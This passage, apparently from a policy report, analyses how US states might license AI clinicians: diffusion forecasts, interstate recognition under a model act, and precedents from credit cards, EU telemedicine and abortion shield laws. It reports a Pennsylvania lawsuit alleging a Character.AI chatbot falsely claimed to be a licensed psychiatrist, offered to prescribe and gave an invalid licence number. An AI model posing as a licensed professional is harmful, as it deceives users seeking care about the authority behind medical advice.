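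To use the logistic curve, a forecaster has to know *r* and the ceiling in advance. The formula above assumes that all 50 states will eventually agree, but a ceiling of 30 might fit nurse practitioners better, and nobody could have known that in 1990. With only one state on the list, we can't tell from the AI data whether the curve will reach 50 or stop at five. The forecast below uses the constant rate, which is cruder but needs only one guess.

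Early data can mislead the simpler model too. Based on the optometrist data through 1983, it would have predicted that the 25th state was more than a century away, but that state came six years later. For the nurse compact, the prediction would have been too early. States joined at about 10% a year in the first three years, which pointed to a 25th member in about 2005, but the 25th state joined in 2015.

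### The permissions that are missing

The table includes only ideas that at least one state adopted, so an average of its rows overstates how fast a typical new idea spreads.

The starting dates have the same bias. The count for optometrists' drugs starts in 1971, but the first bill was in 1937. Including those 34 years would cut the rate for examination drops from 10% to about 2%.

Many proposals are still in that earlier stage. In 2025 legislators in a dozen states introduced bills on letting psychologists prescribe. The bills failed everywhere except New Mexico, which already allowed it and loosened its rules. Virginia voted only to study the idea. Fifteen states considered bills to license naturopaths or expand their prescribing, and in every state the bills failed or passed only after heavy cuts. Five states rejected the compact for advanced practice nurses in 2025.

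Political scientists Mallinson and Jansa point out that many diffusion studies capture a policy partway through its spread, and they show that results change with the date of the study. Their own data cover 83 policies that at least 42 states adopted, which suits their question but would be a very poor sample for estimating how often a new idea succeeds.

Studying only the permissions that spread widely can make a forecast much too high. Suppose ten new permissions start in one year. For three of them, 7% of the remaining states adopt each year, and for the other seven, 0.5% do. After ten years, the three would each have about 26 states and the others two or three. A forecast based only on those three would be 26 states for the next permission, but the average across all ten is about nine.

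### A forecast for AI

For renewals, the closest comparisons are pharmacists' contraceptives (7%), driverless vehicles (5%), nurse practitioners (2%) and the legal sandbox (1%). A range of 2% to 8% covers all but the legal sandbox. The middle estimate is 4%, lower than the figures for contraceptives and driverless vehicles, because failures are missing from the comparisons.

Full autonomy means software that diagnoses patients and starts treatment for a wide range of conditions without a clinician reviewing each case. The closest comparisons are broad prescribing by pharmacists and laser use by optometrists, both at about 1%, and nurse practitioners at 2%. A range of 0.5% to 3%, with a middle estimate of 1%, seems reasonable.

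| Permission | Yearly rate | States by end of 2031 | States by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI renewals, low | 2% | 6 | 10 |
| AI renewals, middle | 4% | 10 | 17 |
| AI renewals, high | 8% | 18 | 29 |
| Full autonomy, low | 0.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Full autonomy, middle | 1% | 2 | 5 |
| Full autonomy, high | 3% | 7 | 13 |

The renewal rows count Utah as the first state because its contract with Doctronic allows autonomous renewals in later phases. They include waivers and pilots as well as laws. They also count every state that has ever given permission, because the model doesn't account for permissions ending. Utah's agreement must end by October 2027, so the number of states with permission in force could be well below these figures.

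### Do recent votes support it?

Bills to let nurse practitioners and physician assistants practise without doctors' oversight are probably the best current measure of resistance to AI clinicians, because the associations that fight these bills are likely to fight AI bills too. Physician assistants practise medicine, usually under a doctor's supervision or in collaboration with one.

In 2025 legislators in at least 19 states introduced at least 50 bills on nurse practitioners' scope of practice, and 33 failed, according to the American Medical Association. Oklahoma's legislature overrode the governor's veto to let nurse practitioners prescribe independently after 6,240 supervised hours. Wisconsin passed a law that took effect in September 2026. By late April 2026, bills to end doctors' involvement had failed in Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Tennessee, Virginia and West Virginia, while New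 Jersey had passed one for nurse practitioners in primary and behavioural health care.

These figures come from an organisation that campaigns against the bills. Counting bills also overstates how often proposals fail, because one state can consider several versions of the same idea. Counting states is fairer. Three of the roughly two dozen states without full practice loosened their rules in two years, or about 6% a year. But Oklahoma's law excludes the most tightly controlled drugs, and New Jersey's covers only some nurse practitioners. By AANP's stricter count, the number of full practice states has grown by one since April 2022, or about 1% a year.

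Physician assistants have had similar results. At least 22 bills to loosen their supervision failed in 13 states in 2025. South Dakota passed such a bill after three years of defeats, but only once legislators had raised the required period of work with a doctor from 2,080 hours to 6,000. In 2026 Maine and Virginia also granted independence to experienced physician assistants, while five states rejected bills, including Idaho, which has given pharmacists some of the broadest powers in the country.

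This record fits the lower half of the range for renewals better than the upper half. The compromise it shows is a long supervised period followed by independence. AI companies could easily accept those terms, because software with enough patients could complete thousands of supervised cases in weeks, while a nurse practitioner needs about three years to work 6,240 hours. Legislators may therefore want to set the period in months as well as cases, so that rare errors have time to appear.

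Permission for AI clinicians may spread faster than independent practice for nurse practitioners did. The cost of running AI has fallen quickly, and Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal, so a state with too few doctors could see it as a cheap way to keep people on their medicines. A company can also offer every state the same product, data and draft bill, and it gains much more from each new state than an individual nurse practitioner does. Permission for driverless vehicles, which also had companies behind it, spread more than twice as fast as nurse practitioners' independence.

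Amos and Goss note that optometrists worked in most counties of almost every state, which helped them with legislators. Companies selling AI clinicians lack this advantage. They may have no employees in most districts, while the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who object to them live and vote there.

The speed of spread also depends on whether states grant permission through legislation or through a sandbox. A legislature can pass a law only when it meets, and four state legislatures, including Texas's, had no regular session in 2026, according to the American College of Surgeons (ACS, 2026). Officials who run a sandbox can sign an agreement at any time of year. If Texas, Arizona, Delaware and Wyoming all used their sandboxes for renewals, the total would reach five states without any new statutes. Reaching 17 would almost certainly require some legislatures to pass laws.

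The model also treats each state's decision as independent, but some events would affect many states at once. Medicare payment for autonomous AI could push the rate above 8%, and a widely reported death could bring it close to zero for years. The true range is therefore wider than the table shows.

The forecast can be tested at the end of 2028, by which time the low rate implies about three states with permission for AI renewals, the middle rate five, and the high rate eight or nine. If Utah is still the only one then, even 2% a year will look too high.

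## Would one state recognise an AI authorised by another?

No state has passed a law requiring it to accept another state's approval of clinical AI. The bills that failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 drew on a model act that would require a state to license a service that another state had fully licensed, unless it found the other state's rules materially less protective of patients.

States already recognise one another's decisions to license people in many occupations, and the results show what a state usually wants before it relies on someone else's check.

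### Universal recognition for people

Under a universal recognition law, a state licenses newcomers who are already licensed in another state, without making them retrain or retake the main examination. Arizona passed the first broad law of this kind in 2019, and it covers most licensed occupations, including medicine.

The applicant must live in Arizona and have held a licence elsewhere for at least a year, in the same field and at the same level of practice. They must have met the first state's education and examination requirements and have a clean enough criminal record. The Arizona board may test them on Arizona law, and if a complaint is still open in another state, the board waits for the outcome. The licence is valid only in Arizona, and its holder must follow Arizona's scope of practice.

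More than 20 states have since passed similar laws, though the count depends on how many exceptions a law can have and still be called universal. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1351* (2020) combined universal licensure with a committee to review the state's licensing rules.

These laws differ most in whether the new state compares the old state's requirements with its own. Suppose a massage therapist trained for 500 hours and moves to a state that requires 750. Under Arizona's 2019 law, she could get a licence after a year of practice despite the shortfall. Pennsylvania's law, from the same year, requires the first state's standards to be substantially equivalent to Pennsylvania's or stricter, so a board there could turn her down.

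The Idaho Code has a similar test for mental health clinicians who treat Idaho patients remotely from another state. They need an unrestricted licence from a state with "substantially similar" requirements, and anyone with a past or pending disciplinary proceeding is ineligible unless the proceeding was only about unpaid fees.

The economists Kihwan Bae and Edward Timmons estimated that universal recognition raised employment among people with occupational credentials by about one percentage point, and that moves into the states that adopted it rose by nearly half among workers whose licences had been hard to transfer. The rise in moves was from a low base, since few licensed workers move between states in any year. Many of the laws also took effect during the pandemic, when employment was swinging for other reasons, which makes the estimates less certain.

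An AI company could not use any of these laws. It has no degree or examination result, and its software does not move house.

### Accountants and the 150-hour rule

Certified public accountants can work across state lines more easily than members of almost any other profession. In nearly every state, an accountant licensed elsewhere can serve clients without getting a second licence or notifying the state board.

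This worked because the states had almost identical entry rules, so each could trust another's accountants as people it would have licensed itself. Every state used the same national examination, and for years nearly all of them also required 150 credit hours of college and a year of experience.

In January 2025 Ohio became the first state to pass a law letting people qualify as accountants with an ordinary bachelor's degree, usually about 120 credit hours, and two years of experience. Other states followed within months, largely because too few people were becoming accountants. An accountant with a valid licence from one state could now be ineligible to practise as a visitor in another that still expected 150 hours.

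In response, many states now check the visiting accountant's own qualifications instead of whether the accountant's home state has equivalent rules. A 2026 Idaho law requires visiting accountants to hold a valid home licence, meet Idaho's education and experience rules, and accept the authority of Idaho's board to discipline them, according to PolicyRisk's *H 0563* (2026). The law passed both chambers with no votes against. It also requires legislators to approve the board's rules from July 2026, which PolicyRisk notes could slow updates.

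Changing one entry requirement, while keeping the same examination, was enough to make legislatures across the country revisit their accountancy laws. Clinical AI has no common examination yet, and companies update their software far more often than states change degree requirements.

### Three routes in the model act

Section 4(f) of the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), in the version published in August, gives a company approved elsewhere three routes to a licence. Although the section is headed "Reciprocity", a state that passed the act would accept other states' approvals whether or not those states accepted its own.

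The first route is from one sandbox to another. A company in another state's sandbox becomes eligible to enter this state's sandbox once it completes an application, provided it is in good standing and has no active or pending disciplinary action. The director of this state's licensing division must first have recognised the other sandbox as "substantially similar". The other sandbox can be for clinical AI or for health technology in general.

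After that, the director can treat the company like any other newcomer, by limiting it to certain counties or conditions, capping its number of patients, or requiring doctors to confirm a set number of cases before the software acts alone. But the company may exceed the cap for patients who consent if a doctor attests that they meet one of six criteria, such as having several chronic illnesses. Many people who need regular prescription renewals would qualify.

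Under the second route, a company with FDA clearance for a specific use is automatically eligible for a state licence for that use. The director can add conditions on reporting, auditing and testing, but must keep them as close as practicable to existing FDA requirements. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* page, which urges legislators to pass the bill, presents this as a way to work with the FDA.

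Elsewhere the act covers devices with "clearance, authorization, or approval", which are different FDA decisions, but this clause mentions only clearance. IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, first reached the market in 2018 with an authorisation, through the FDA's route for new types of device. A company whose device was authorised but not cleared might have to argue that the drafters meant to include it. No autonomous prescribing service can qualify under the clause yet, because the FDA has cleared none.

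The third route, from licence to licence, is the most far-reaching. The director "shall grant" a licence to a company with a current, unrestricted authorisation to provide "substantially similar" clinical AI services in another state, unless one of three things is true:

- The other state's regulatory framework is "materially less protective of patient safety" than the act.
- The company is not in good standing, or faces pending disciplinary action.
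- The company is asking for a wider scope of practice, or more autonomy, than the first state allowed.

A company admitted this way also skips the provisional requirements, which for a newcomer usually mean at least two years in the sandbox.

The first exception is easier for a company to get past than the test Pennsylvania uses for people. Pennsylvania's test is whether the other state's standards are at least equivalent, while the model act allows a weaker framework as long as the gap is not "material", a word it does not define. The director must also support a refusal with written findings and substantial evidence, and the company can challenge it in court.

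The comparison is also between frameworks. If two states had both passed the model act, their laws would be identical, and neither could easily call the other's less protective. But each state's director sets its safety benchmarks, and one might set them much lower than the other. A court would have to decide whether "framework" covers only the statute or also the benchmarks and their enforcement.

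A state using the model act might not be able to recognise Utah's approvals through these routes, and Utah is the only state with clinical AI pilots. Doctronic has an agreement that waives certain rules, so it may not be a "licensee" for the first route, and the agreement is too limited to be an "unrestricted" authorisation for the third.

### Changes between versions

The January 2026 version, the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act*, had the same three routes, but an 11-member board decided on licences. By August the director decided, with advice from a nine-member board.

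The January text also excused companies on the third route from "initial" licensing requirements, and the August text excuses them from "provisional" ones. Neither word is clear. The August text lists insurance and a surety bond among the requirements for a provisional licence, which suggests that a recognised company could skip them, but it also requires every applicant to submit proof of both. A state adopting the act should settle this, because an injured patient would claim against the insurance.

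The Cicero Institute posted version 2.1 on 25 September. Nonalgorithmic describes it as having the same two-year provisional licence and 90-day deadline for the state's decision.

### What Iowa, Idaho and ALEC copied

The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) contained all three routes, with a board making the decisions. Its first route was looser than the model's because it left out the bar on companies with pending disciplinary action and made companies from another state's sandbox eligible for "licensure", not just for entry to Iowa's own sandbox. Read literally, the bill would have let a company still being tested in another state apply for an ordinary Iowa licence. That may have been a drafting error, but companies would have relied on the wording. The bill went to committee on 18 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *HSB766* (2026), and did not pass.

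The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026) was introduced on 25 March and did not get past the House Business Committee. According to summaries by BillTrack50 (*H0945*, 2026) and Miller (*House Bill 945*, 2026), it had the same title, board and sandbox as the January model. It probably had the same recognition clauses too, though neither summary mentions them.

Miller wrote for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which scored the bill at minus six, though one might expect a free-market group to like it. The group objected partly because the bill would create a new agency and make companies get state approval before entering the market. A licensing bill can therefore lose votes both from doctors who think it allows too much and from people who dislike licensing altogether.

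The recognition clauses in ALEC's draft match those in the August model almost word for word. More than 400 state legislators attended ALEC's 2026 annual meeting in Orlando, so the group could plausibly spread the same text to many states.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs software that renews prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. State A has given it a full licence to renew 150 drugs, based on tests of version 3. The company now uses version 4 and applies to renew 190 drugs in State B, which has passed the August model act.

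| Question in State B | Deciding clause | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company go through B's sandbox? | 4(f)(3) | No |
| Can B object to State A's rules? | 4(f)(3)(A) | Only if they are materially less protective |
| Can it renew all 190 drugs? | 4(f)(3)(C) | Not by recognition, because A allowed 150 |
| Can it use version 4? | 4(f)(3) | Probably, if the service is "substantially similar" |
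| Does an open complaint in A matter? | 4(f)(3)(B) | Only once it is a pending disciplinary action |
| Who investigates if a patient in B is harmed? | 3(i) and 8(g) | B's licensing director |

The director has 30 days to check that the application is complete before the 90-day limit for a decision begins. If the director misses that limit, the applicant automatically receives a provisional licence, which lasts another 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first.

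Section 7 also conflicts with the first answer. It makes every initial licence provisional for at least two years, with an exception for companies that show good results early but none for companies recognised from elsewhere. A court would probably follow the recognition clause because it is more specific, but B's director could reasonably argue that section 7 prevails.

**The drug list.** Because of the extra 40 drugs, the company loses its right to automatic recognition. The act does not specify what happens to the other 150. The sensible solution would be for the director to license the company for those 150 alone, using a separate power to impose "reasonable conditions or limitations". The company would then need another way to add the 40. The act has a procedure for moving from supervised to autonomous work, but none for extending the drug list.

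Another clause, in section 8, might let the company add drugs without asking permission. It places an act within a company's scope if the act fits the software's validated specifications "as submitted to the Division Director". Because the wording is "submitted" rather than "approved", the company could send in new specifications that cover the 40 drugs and argue that its scope had grown. It would still have to meet the standard of care for each renewal, but the state would find out only afterwards whether it had.

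If State A tested version 3 of an AI and the company then updated it, State B's patients would get version 4. No clause requires a company to have an update approved first. Recognition works for people mainly because a nurse who crosses a border is still the nurse the first state examined.

Companies must report on performance once a year, and the director can suspend a licence if the results get worse. If the company handles 10,000 renewals a month in State B, and serious errors rise from one in 1,000 under version 3 to three in 1,000 under version 4, there will be 360 serious errors in a year instead of 120. The company must also report each case of serious harm, but the act sets no deadline, and a patient's illness may never be connected with a renewal.

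The act requires companies to keep a copy of every version for two years, so that an investigator can replay a decision. The January text covered the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The August text exempts outside components that the company cannot access, such as general-purpose language models. If a company built its service on another firm's model and that model changed, there might be no copy of the earlier version.

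State B could fix much of this for one company by licensing it on condition that any new version pass a test first. A general rule for all companies would be harder to adopt, because if it created a material barrier to entry, it would need six votes from the nine-member board and written findings that it was the least restrictive way to deal with a proven risk.

If patients in State A have complained but its director has not started disciplinary action, State B must ignore the complaints unless they mean the company is no longer in good standing. Arizona would make a human applicant with such complaints wait. State A also has no duty to tell State B about the complaints.

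The same gap exists after State B grants the licence. If State A later suspends the company, B's licence continues until B's own director acts, whereas under the doctors' compact a suspension spreads automatically.

If the AI harms a patient in State B, that state's director can investigate, demand records and suspend the licence, and the company must name an official who accepts legal papers. State B's medical board cannot discipline the company, because the act gives the director exclusive authority. But the act does not set up a way for states to help each other, such as the nurse compact's shared database and subpoenas that work across state borders. If a fault harmed 20 people in ten states, each director might see two cases and attribute them to chance.

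An injured patient could sue, since the act says that a provider–patient relationship exists when someone reasonably relies on the service. Recognition might help the patient, because the act caps damages for pain and suffering only for companies in the sandbox, and a company that skipped State B's sandbox would not have that protection. Utah's draft law would go further and let the patient sue anyone who controls the software.

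### Would a pharmacy in another state fill the prescription?

A renewal that is legal in State A might still be unusable at a pharmacy in State C, because State A can't require that pharmacy to fill it. Pharmacists routinely fill prescriptions from doctors licensed in other states, but they do so because their own state's law allows it.

The question of recognition hardly arises at the moment, because doctors authorise every Doctronic renewal and a pharmacist in Nevada would see an ordinary prescription from a Utah doctor. In the later phases of the pilot, the prescription would still carry a doctor's name, but the doctor might never have seen the case. Some states require a prescriber to have a real relationship with the patient, so a pharmacist who knew how the service worked could have doubts about filling the prescription.

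Under the model act, the company would be the prescriber. Whether State C's pharmacists could fill the order would depend on how C's law defines a prescriber. A company with an AI licence would not qualify if the law lists professions, such as doctors, dentists and nurse practitioners, but it may qualify if the law covers anyone whom another state has authorised to prescribe. Federal law leaves states to decide who counts as a practitioner.

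The model act does not address this. It lets a licensed company issue orders for services "rendered within this State", except for controlled drugs, and leaves dispensing to people authorised under state law. Even in the company's own state, it does not require a pharmacy to fill the order. Pharmacists can generally refuse a prescription they think is unsafe, and they often phone the prescriber when a dose looks wrong. The act requires a company to have a medical director, but not to have anyone available to take such calls.

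This would be a minor nuisance for most patients, because the company could send prescriptions only to pharmacies in its own state or to a mail-order pharmacy that had checked the law. It would matter most to people who live near a border or who run out of a blood-pressure drug while travelling.

### Recognition before there is evidence

The argument for early recognition starts from the shortage of clinicians. The Cicero Institute describes provider shortages and long waits as "present harms, not hypothetical ones", and requiring a company to repeat a two-year trial in every state would prolong them. Each new trial would also cost the company money and might yield no new information.

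The strongest version of this argument is statistical. If software handles 3,000 cases without a serious error, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. If 20 states each ran a separate trial with 500 patients, no state could show a rate that low from its own trial, even with no serious errors. The combined 10,000 patients would be more than enough.

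But this is an argument for sharing data, which states could do without accepting one another's licences. The model act instructs directors to align their benchmarks and monitoring plans with those of other states as far as practicable, but it does not instruct them to pool the results.

One argument against early recognition is that a state passing the model act today would be promising to accept other states' decisions before any of them had made one. The renewal software in Utah has not acted alone, and most of the state's medical board wanted the pilot suspended. By contrast, states began sharing nurse licences in 2000, after decades of using a common examination.

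There is also no agreement on how good the software must be. Tanner reports that at a health summit in New York, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asked whether 95% accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or whether 80% or 70% would do. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. The act requires a director to grant the licence unless they can decide that the other state's rules are "materially less protective", and they have little basis for deciding that without an agreed threshold.

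In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association rejects the idea of licensing AI as a physician. The model act avoids that label by creating a new type of provider, but a medical association is unlikely to care much about the difference if the new provider can diagnose and prescribe.

The case against recognition is stronger for the third route than for the first. A state that admits a company to its own sandbox because another state has vetted it saves some paperwork, and can still cap patient numbers and require doctors to review cases. If it grants a full licence instead, it gives up the trial period in which it would find out whether the other state was right. Recognition between sandboxes is therefore likely to come first, probably among a few states that already run them.

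A state that did want to recognise full licences could make them much safer by copying the approach states take to accountants. It could check the product by recognising only the version and drug list that the first state tested, and it could require the company to report within days any complaint or suspension elsewhere.

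## Can an AI company choose the most permissive state?

An AI company can choose where to launch, but the law that applies depends on where the patient is. Utah's permission covers only patients in Utah. If the same software renewed a prescription for someone in Idaho, the company would be subject to Idaho law, and Idaho's practice act doesn't allow software to do this.

Companies can still try to shop for a favourable state in three ways:

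- They can get permission in one lenient state and treat patients everywhere under it. The patient-location rule forbids this.
- They can launch where permission is easiest to get, then use the results to persuade other states. This is legal, and Doctronic seems to be doing it.
- They can avoid asking for permission, either by calling the product information or wellness advice, or by having a licensed doctor approve the software's decisions in bulk. The legality of this depends on what the software does and how carefully the doctor looks.

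The patient-location rule is not inevitable. American credit cards and European telemedicine both follow the law of the provider's location instead.

### Credit cards moved to South Dakota

In the 1970s Minnesota limited credit card interest to 12% a year, while Nebraska allowed 18% on balances under $1,000. The First National Bank of Omaha offered its cards to Minnesotans at Nebraska's rates, and Marquette National Bank, a competitor in Minneapolis, sued. In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Nebraska bank. Federal banking law let a national bank charge the interest allowed by the state where it was located, and the Court held that the bank was still located in Nebraska when it lent to Minnesotans. Justice Brennan accepted that this would weaken other states' limits, but left any remedy to Congress.

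South Dakota's legislature abolished its interest cap in 1980 and invited Citibank, which was losing money on cards under New York's limits. Citibank moved its card business to Sioux Falls, and Delaware passed a similar law in 1981 to attract other banks. New Yorkers with a Citibank card then paid interest under South Dakota law instead of New York law. Several states loosened their own caps to keep their banks from leaving.

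South Dakota's law applied in New York only because a federal statute made it apply there, and no federal statute does the same for medical licences.

South Dakota also got the jobs, while most of the people paying the higher rates lived elsewhere. By contrast, if Utah's rules on AI are too loose, Utah patients will bear the harm, and they vote for the state's legislators. That gives Utah a good reason to be careful, but the reason would mostly disappear if Congress let one state's approval apply nationwide.

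### Europe follows the provider for remote care

In the European Union, the law of the provider's country governs entirely remote care. The leading decision is the EU Court of Justice's *Asunto C-115/24* (2025), which arose from a dispute about straightening teeth.

A group of companies sells clear plastic aligners under the brand DrSmile. An Austrian patient visits a partner dentist in Austria, who takes a medical history, scans the jaw and does any preparatory work. The dentist sends the images and a recommendation to a clinic in Germany, which holds the contract with the patient. The patient regularly sends the clinic photographs of their teeth through an app. The Austrian dentists' chamber sued one of the partner dentists, arguing that she was helping a foreign company practise dentistry in Austria without Austrian authorisation.

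The Court held that German law, including German standards of quality and safety, governs the clinic's remote work, while Austrian law governs what the dentist does in her own surgery. It treated the two services separately, so it makes no difference which is larger. The judges also rejected the idea that the clinic had travelled to Austria by hiring a dentist there, reasoning that only the service travels in telemedicine.

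Under the ruling, care counts as telemedicine only if the provider and patient are never in the same place for it, so a single physical examination falls under the law of the country where it happens. The patient's home country can also apply its usual conditions for reimbursement.

The ruling also covers only health care by a health professional, and software is not one. But the EU directive's definition also includes any person regarded as a health professional under the law of the country of treatment, which for telemedicine is the provider's own country. If a member state gave an AI company that status, the company might argue that it could treat patients across the EU under that state's law. The Court had no reason to consider this argument, and the software would still need to meet EU-wide rules on medical devices.

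Lawyers at Taylor Wessing (2025) read the judgment as covering all regulated health professions, including psychotherapists and pharmacists, and thought it unclear how national legislators would respond. A German case shows how a patient's country that cannot regulate the doctor may still try to regulate the advertising. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a service in which German patients fill in an online questionnaire, doctors in Ireland write prescriptions from the answers, and a mail-order pharmacy sends the drugs. The doctor and patient never speak, even by phone. According to heise online's *Diagnosis via click*, the platform treats problems such as hair loss, acne and erectile dysfunction. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has asked the EU court whether Germany may ban advertising for such treatment.

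Europe's rule also relies on EU law setting minimum training for doctors, dentists, nurses and pharmacists, which gives Austria some assurance about a German dentist. No equivalent minimum exists for AI clinicians. Hall & Wilcox's *Cross-border healthcare provided via telemedicine* points out that not all countries follow the EU. Australia, much like the American states, regulates practitioners who treat patients there, even if the practitioners are elsewhere.

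### Abortion shield laws

An American state can also weaken the patient-location rule by refusing to help another state enforce it. Abortion is the hard case because states disagree about whether it should be legal at all.

Thirteen states ban abortion at every stage of pregnancy. Eight others have shield laws that protect clinicians who prescribe abortion pills by telehealth to patients in states with bans, according to ABC News' *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026). A shield law typically bars officials from extraditing the clinician, helping the other state's investigators or enforcing its court judgments, and may stop the clinician's own board from disciplining them. The clinician still breaks the law of the patient's state, but that state has few ways to act unless the clinician enters it. Hageseth, the Colorado doctor jailed in California over an online prescription, had no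 such protection.

These laws affect many patients. *Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court* (Henderson, 2026) cites an estimate by the Guttmacher Institute, a research group, that telehealth providers supplied 91,000 abortions to people in states with total bans in 2025, including about 9,350 in Louisiana. Louisiana relies on another group's count of roughly 1,000 a month.

Texas was among the first to test a shield law in court. It won a civil judgment of more than $100,000 against Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor accused of prescribing abortion pills to a woman near Dallas. A New York county clerk refused to file the judgment, so Texas sued him. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that a New York judge dismissed the case on 31 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judge Rejects Texas’ Efforts to Collect Abortion Pill Fine* (2025) reports that the judge found Carpenter's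 services were "legally protected health activity" under New York law. Hoodline's *Texas Appeals As Ulster Clerk Stands Firm In Abortion Judgment Showdown* (2026) reports that Texas appealed in May 2026. Louisiana has brought criminal charges against doctors in New York and California, and the governors of both states refused to extradite them.

On 30 September 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the U.S. Supreme Court to let them sue New York, Massachusetts and California directly in that court. The plaintiff states' *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* argues that shield laws break states' constitutional duty to respect one another's laws and judgments, violate the equal sovereignty of states, obstruct interstate commerce and create a public nuisance. They also sued 30 out-of-state pill providers in a federal court in Louisiana the same day.

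In their *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed on 30 November, New York, Massachusetts and California reply that other courts can settle these questions and that the three states challenging them lack standing and have claims without merit. Mary Ziegler, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks the challengers have weakened their case by not first asking a shield state's highest court to make its officials cooperate, according to ABC News. Eighteen other Republican attorneys general and 52 members of Congress have since backed the challenge. By 3 December the Court had not said whether it would take the case, and providers were still mailing pills.

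If the Court strikes down the shield laws, patients' states will find it easier to act against out-of-state providers, including AI companies. If the laws survive, a state that wanted to protect its AI companies could model its own law on them.

A shield law would probably protect an AI company less well than it protects a doctor. Carpenter can earn a living in New York without going to Texas. A company that wanted millions of Texan customers would probably need pharmacies, payment firms and investors with business in Texas, and Texas could put pressure on all of them. The company would also need a home state willing to defend it against other states. New York has done that over abortion, which many of its voters care about deeply, but few voters are likely to feel as strongly about a prescription service.

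Abortion also shows that evidence does little to settle disagreements about values. FDA scientists have repeatedly found abortion pills safe and effective, but the states with bans object to abortion itself. Similarly, some opponents of AI clinicians would accept good trial results, but others think a human must answer for each treatment decision and will not change their minds because the software makes fewer errors. A state where that view is common may never recognise another state's approval, and may prosecute companies that rely on it.

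Shared discipline has the same problem. The doctors' compact suspends licenses automatically, which works well only while its members broadly agree on what deserves suspension. A compact for AI would need rules for cases where one state punishes conduct that another allows.

### Starting where permission is easiest

When Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, Arizona and Texas also had AI sandboxes and Wyoming was creating one, according to MeriTalk SLG, a news site on government technology. Delaware has one too. So far, the companies that want software to prescribe have gone to Utah.

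Timing explains part of this. Utah's programme dates from 2024, and its office had already signed agreements with ElizaChat and with Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra. Doctronic signed in October 2025, before the Texas sandbox opened in January 2026.

Who has to agree probably matters even more. Utah's office and its licensing division could sign with Doctronic without the medical board's consent. In Texas, a company would probably need approval from the agency that regulates the activity. For prescribing, that could be the medical board, which fought Teladoc for more than two years.

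Texas also allows sandbox tests of up to 36 months, compared with a maximum of 24 under Doctronic's contract, and it has about nine times as many people as Utah. If the Texas board ever agreed to a renewal pilot, companies would have a strong reason to go there.

A sandbox may also bring some federal goodwill. According to a legal note on JD Supra, the programmes in Utah and Texas may satisfy the Trump administration's demand for "minimally burdensome" regulation of AI.

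Utah openly wants other states to follow it. Its office plans to publish the pilot's findings to help create a national model. It has also promised to measure whether patients take their medicines, how safe the service is and what it costs. But most of those measurements await the later phases, so for now the main evidence a company can show other states is how often its own doctors agreed with its software.

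Even good results from Utah might not apply everywhere. Utah has the youngest population of any state. Older patients tend to take more medicines and have weaker kidneys, so Utah's error rate could understate the rate in Florida or Maine. A state that relied on Utah's data should at least ask for results broken down by age and number of medicines.

Launching in a permissive state is not bad in itself, since some state has to go first and a small one with monthly reports and a cap on patients is a reasonable place to start. The main danger is that other states treat a launch as proof of safety. Utah's choice to let a company test its software shows only that officials thought the risk acceptable under supervision, not that the software can work alone.

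### Calling it something else

A company can avoid the licensing question by describing its product as information, wellness advice or entertainment. Before its agreement with Utah, Doctronic had a free chatbot that answered health questions. General health information has never needed a licence, and it can be hard to say when a chatbot's answer about a patient's own symptoms becomes a diagnosis.

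Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies tests how far such a label protects a company. The company runs Character.AI, where users chat with fictional personalities. According to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026), a state investigator opened an account and found a character called Emilie, described as a "doctor of psychiatry". He told the character that he felt sad, empty and unmotivated. The suit alleges that the chatbot offered to schedule an assessment, claimed it could prescribe, and gave him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

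The investigator asked the chatbot whether it could assess him for antidepressants, and it answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor", according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

Pennsylvania used its existing Medical Practice Act to sue Character.AI. The act makes it unlawful for any person to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence. The state's announcement of the suit applies the act to any "individual or entity" that claims to be a licensed professional. The State Board of Medicine filed the case, according to Spotlight PA (2026), and officials hinted that there could be more. The board wants the Commonwealth Court to order the company to stop immediately. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes the suit as the state's first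 against a chatbot's owner over medical content.

The company is based in California, so the suit also shows a patient's state enforcing its own law against out-of-state software. A state that lets AI companies apply for permission can still pursue those that don't. Texas, for example, runs a sandbox but has investigated Character.AI over chatbots that pose as mental health professionals.

Pennsylvania has a relatively easy case if it can prove what its investigator saw, because falsely claiming a licence is a long-established offence. The company can argue that its characters are fiction and that users know it. A chatbot that clearly told users it was not a doctor, but still gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan, would be a harder case for the state and a more important one for AI clinicians.

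A company cannot rely on the "general information" label once a patient needs a prescription drug. A pharmacy cannot dispense blood-pressure tablets without a prescription, so a company that wants to treat people has to find a prescriber.

### A doctor who signs a great many prescriptions

The simplest option is for the company to hire a licensed doctor to approve each decision. The software is then only advising, and the company generally needs no special permission. The doctors' licensing compact lets one doctor get licences in about 40 states fairly quickly, so a company could offer supervised prescription renewals across most of the country without any state ruling on its software. Some states do not accept an online questionnaire alone as the basis for a prescription, so the company might have to add a video call there.

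The weak point is how long the doctor spends on each case. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, $4 buys 96 seconds of their time, with nothing left for the company's other costs. A careful five-minute review would cost $12.50. A company charging $4 therefore has to lose money on each renewal, make its reviews very short or persuade a state to let the software act alone.

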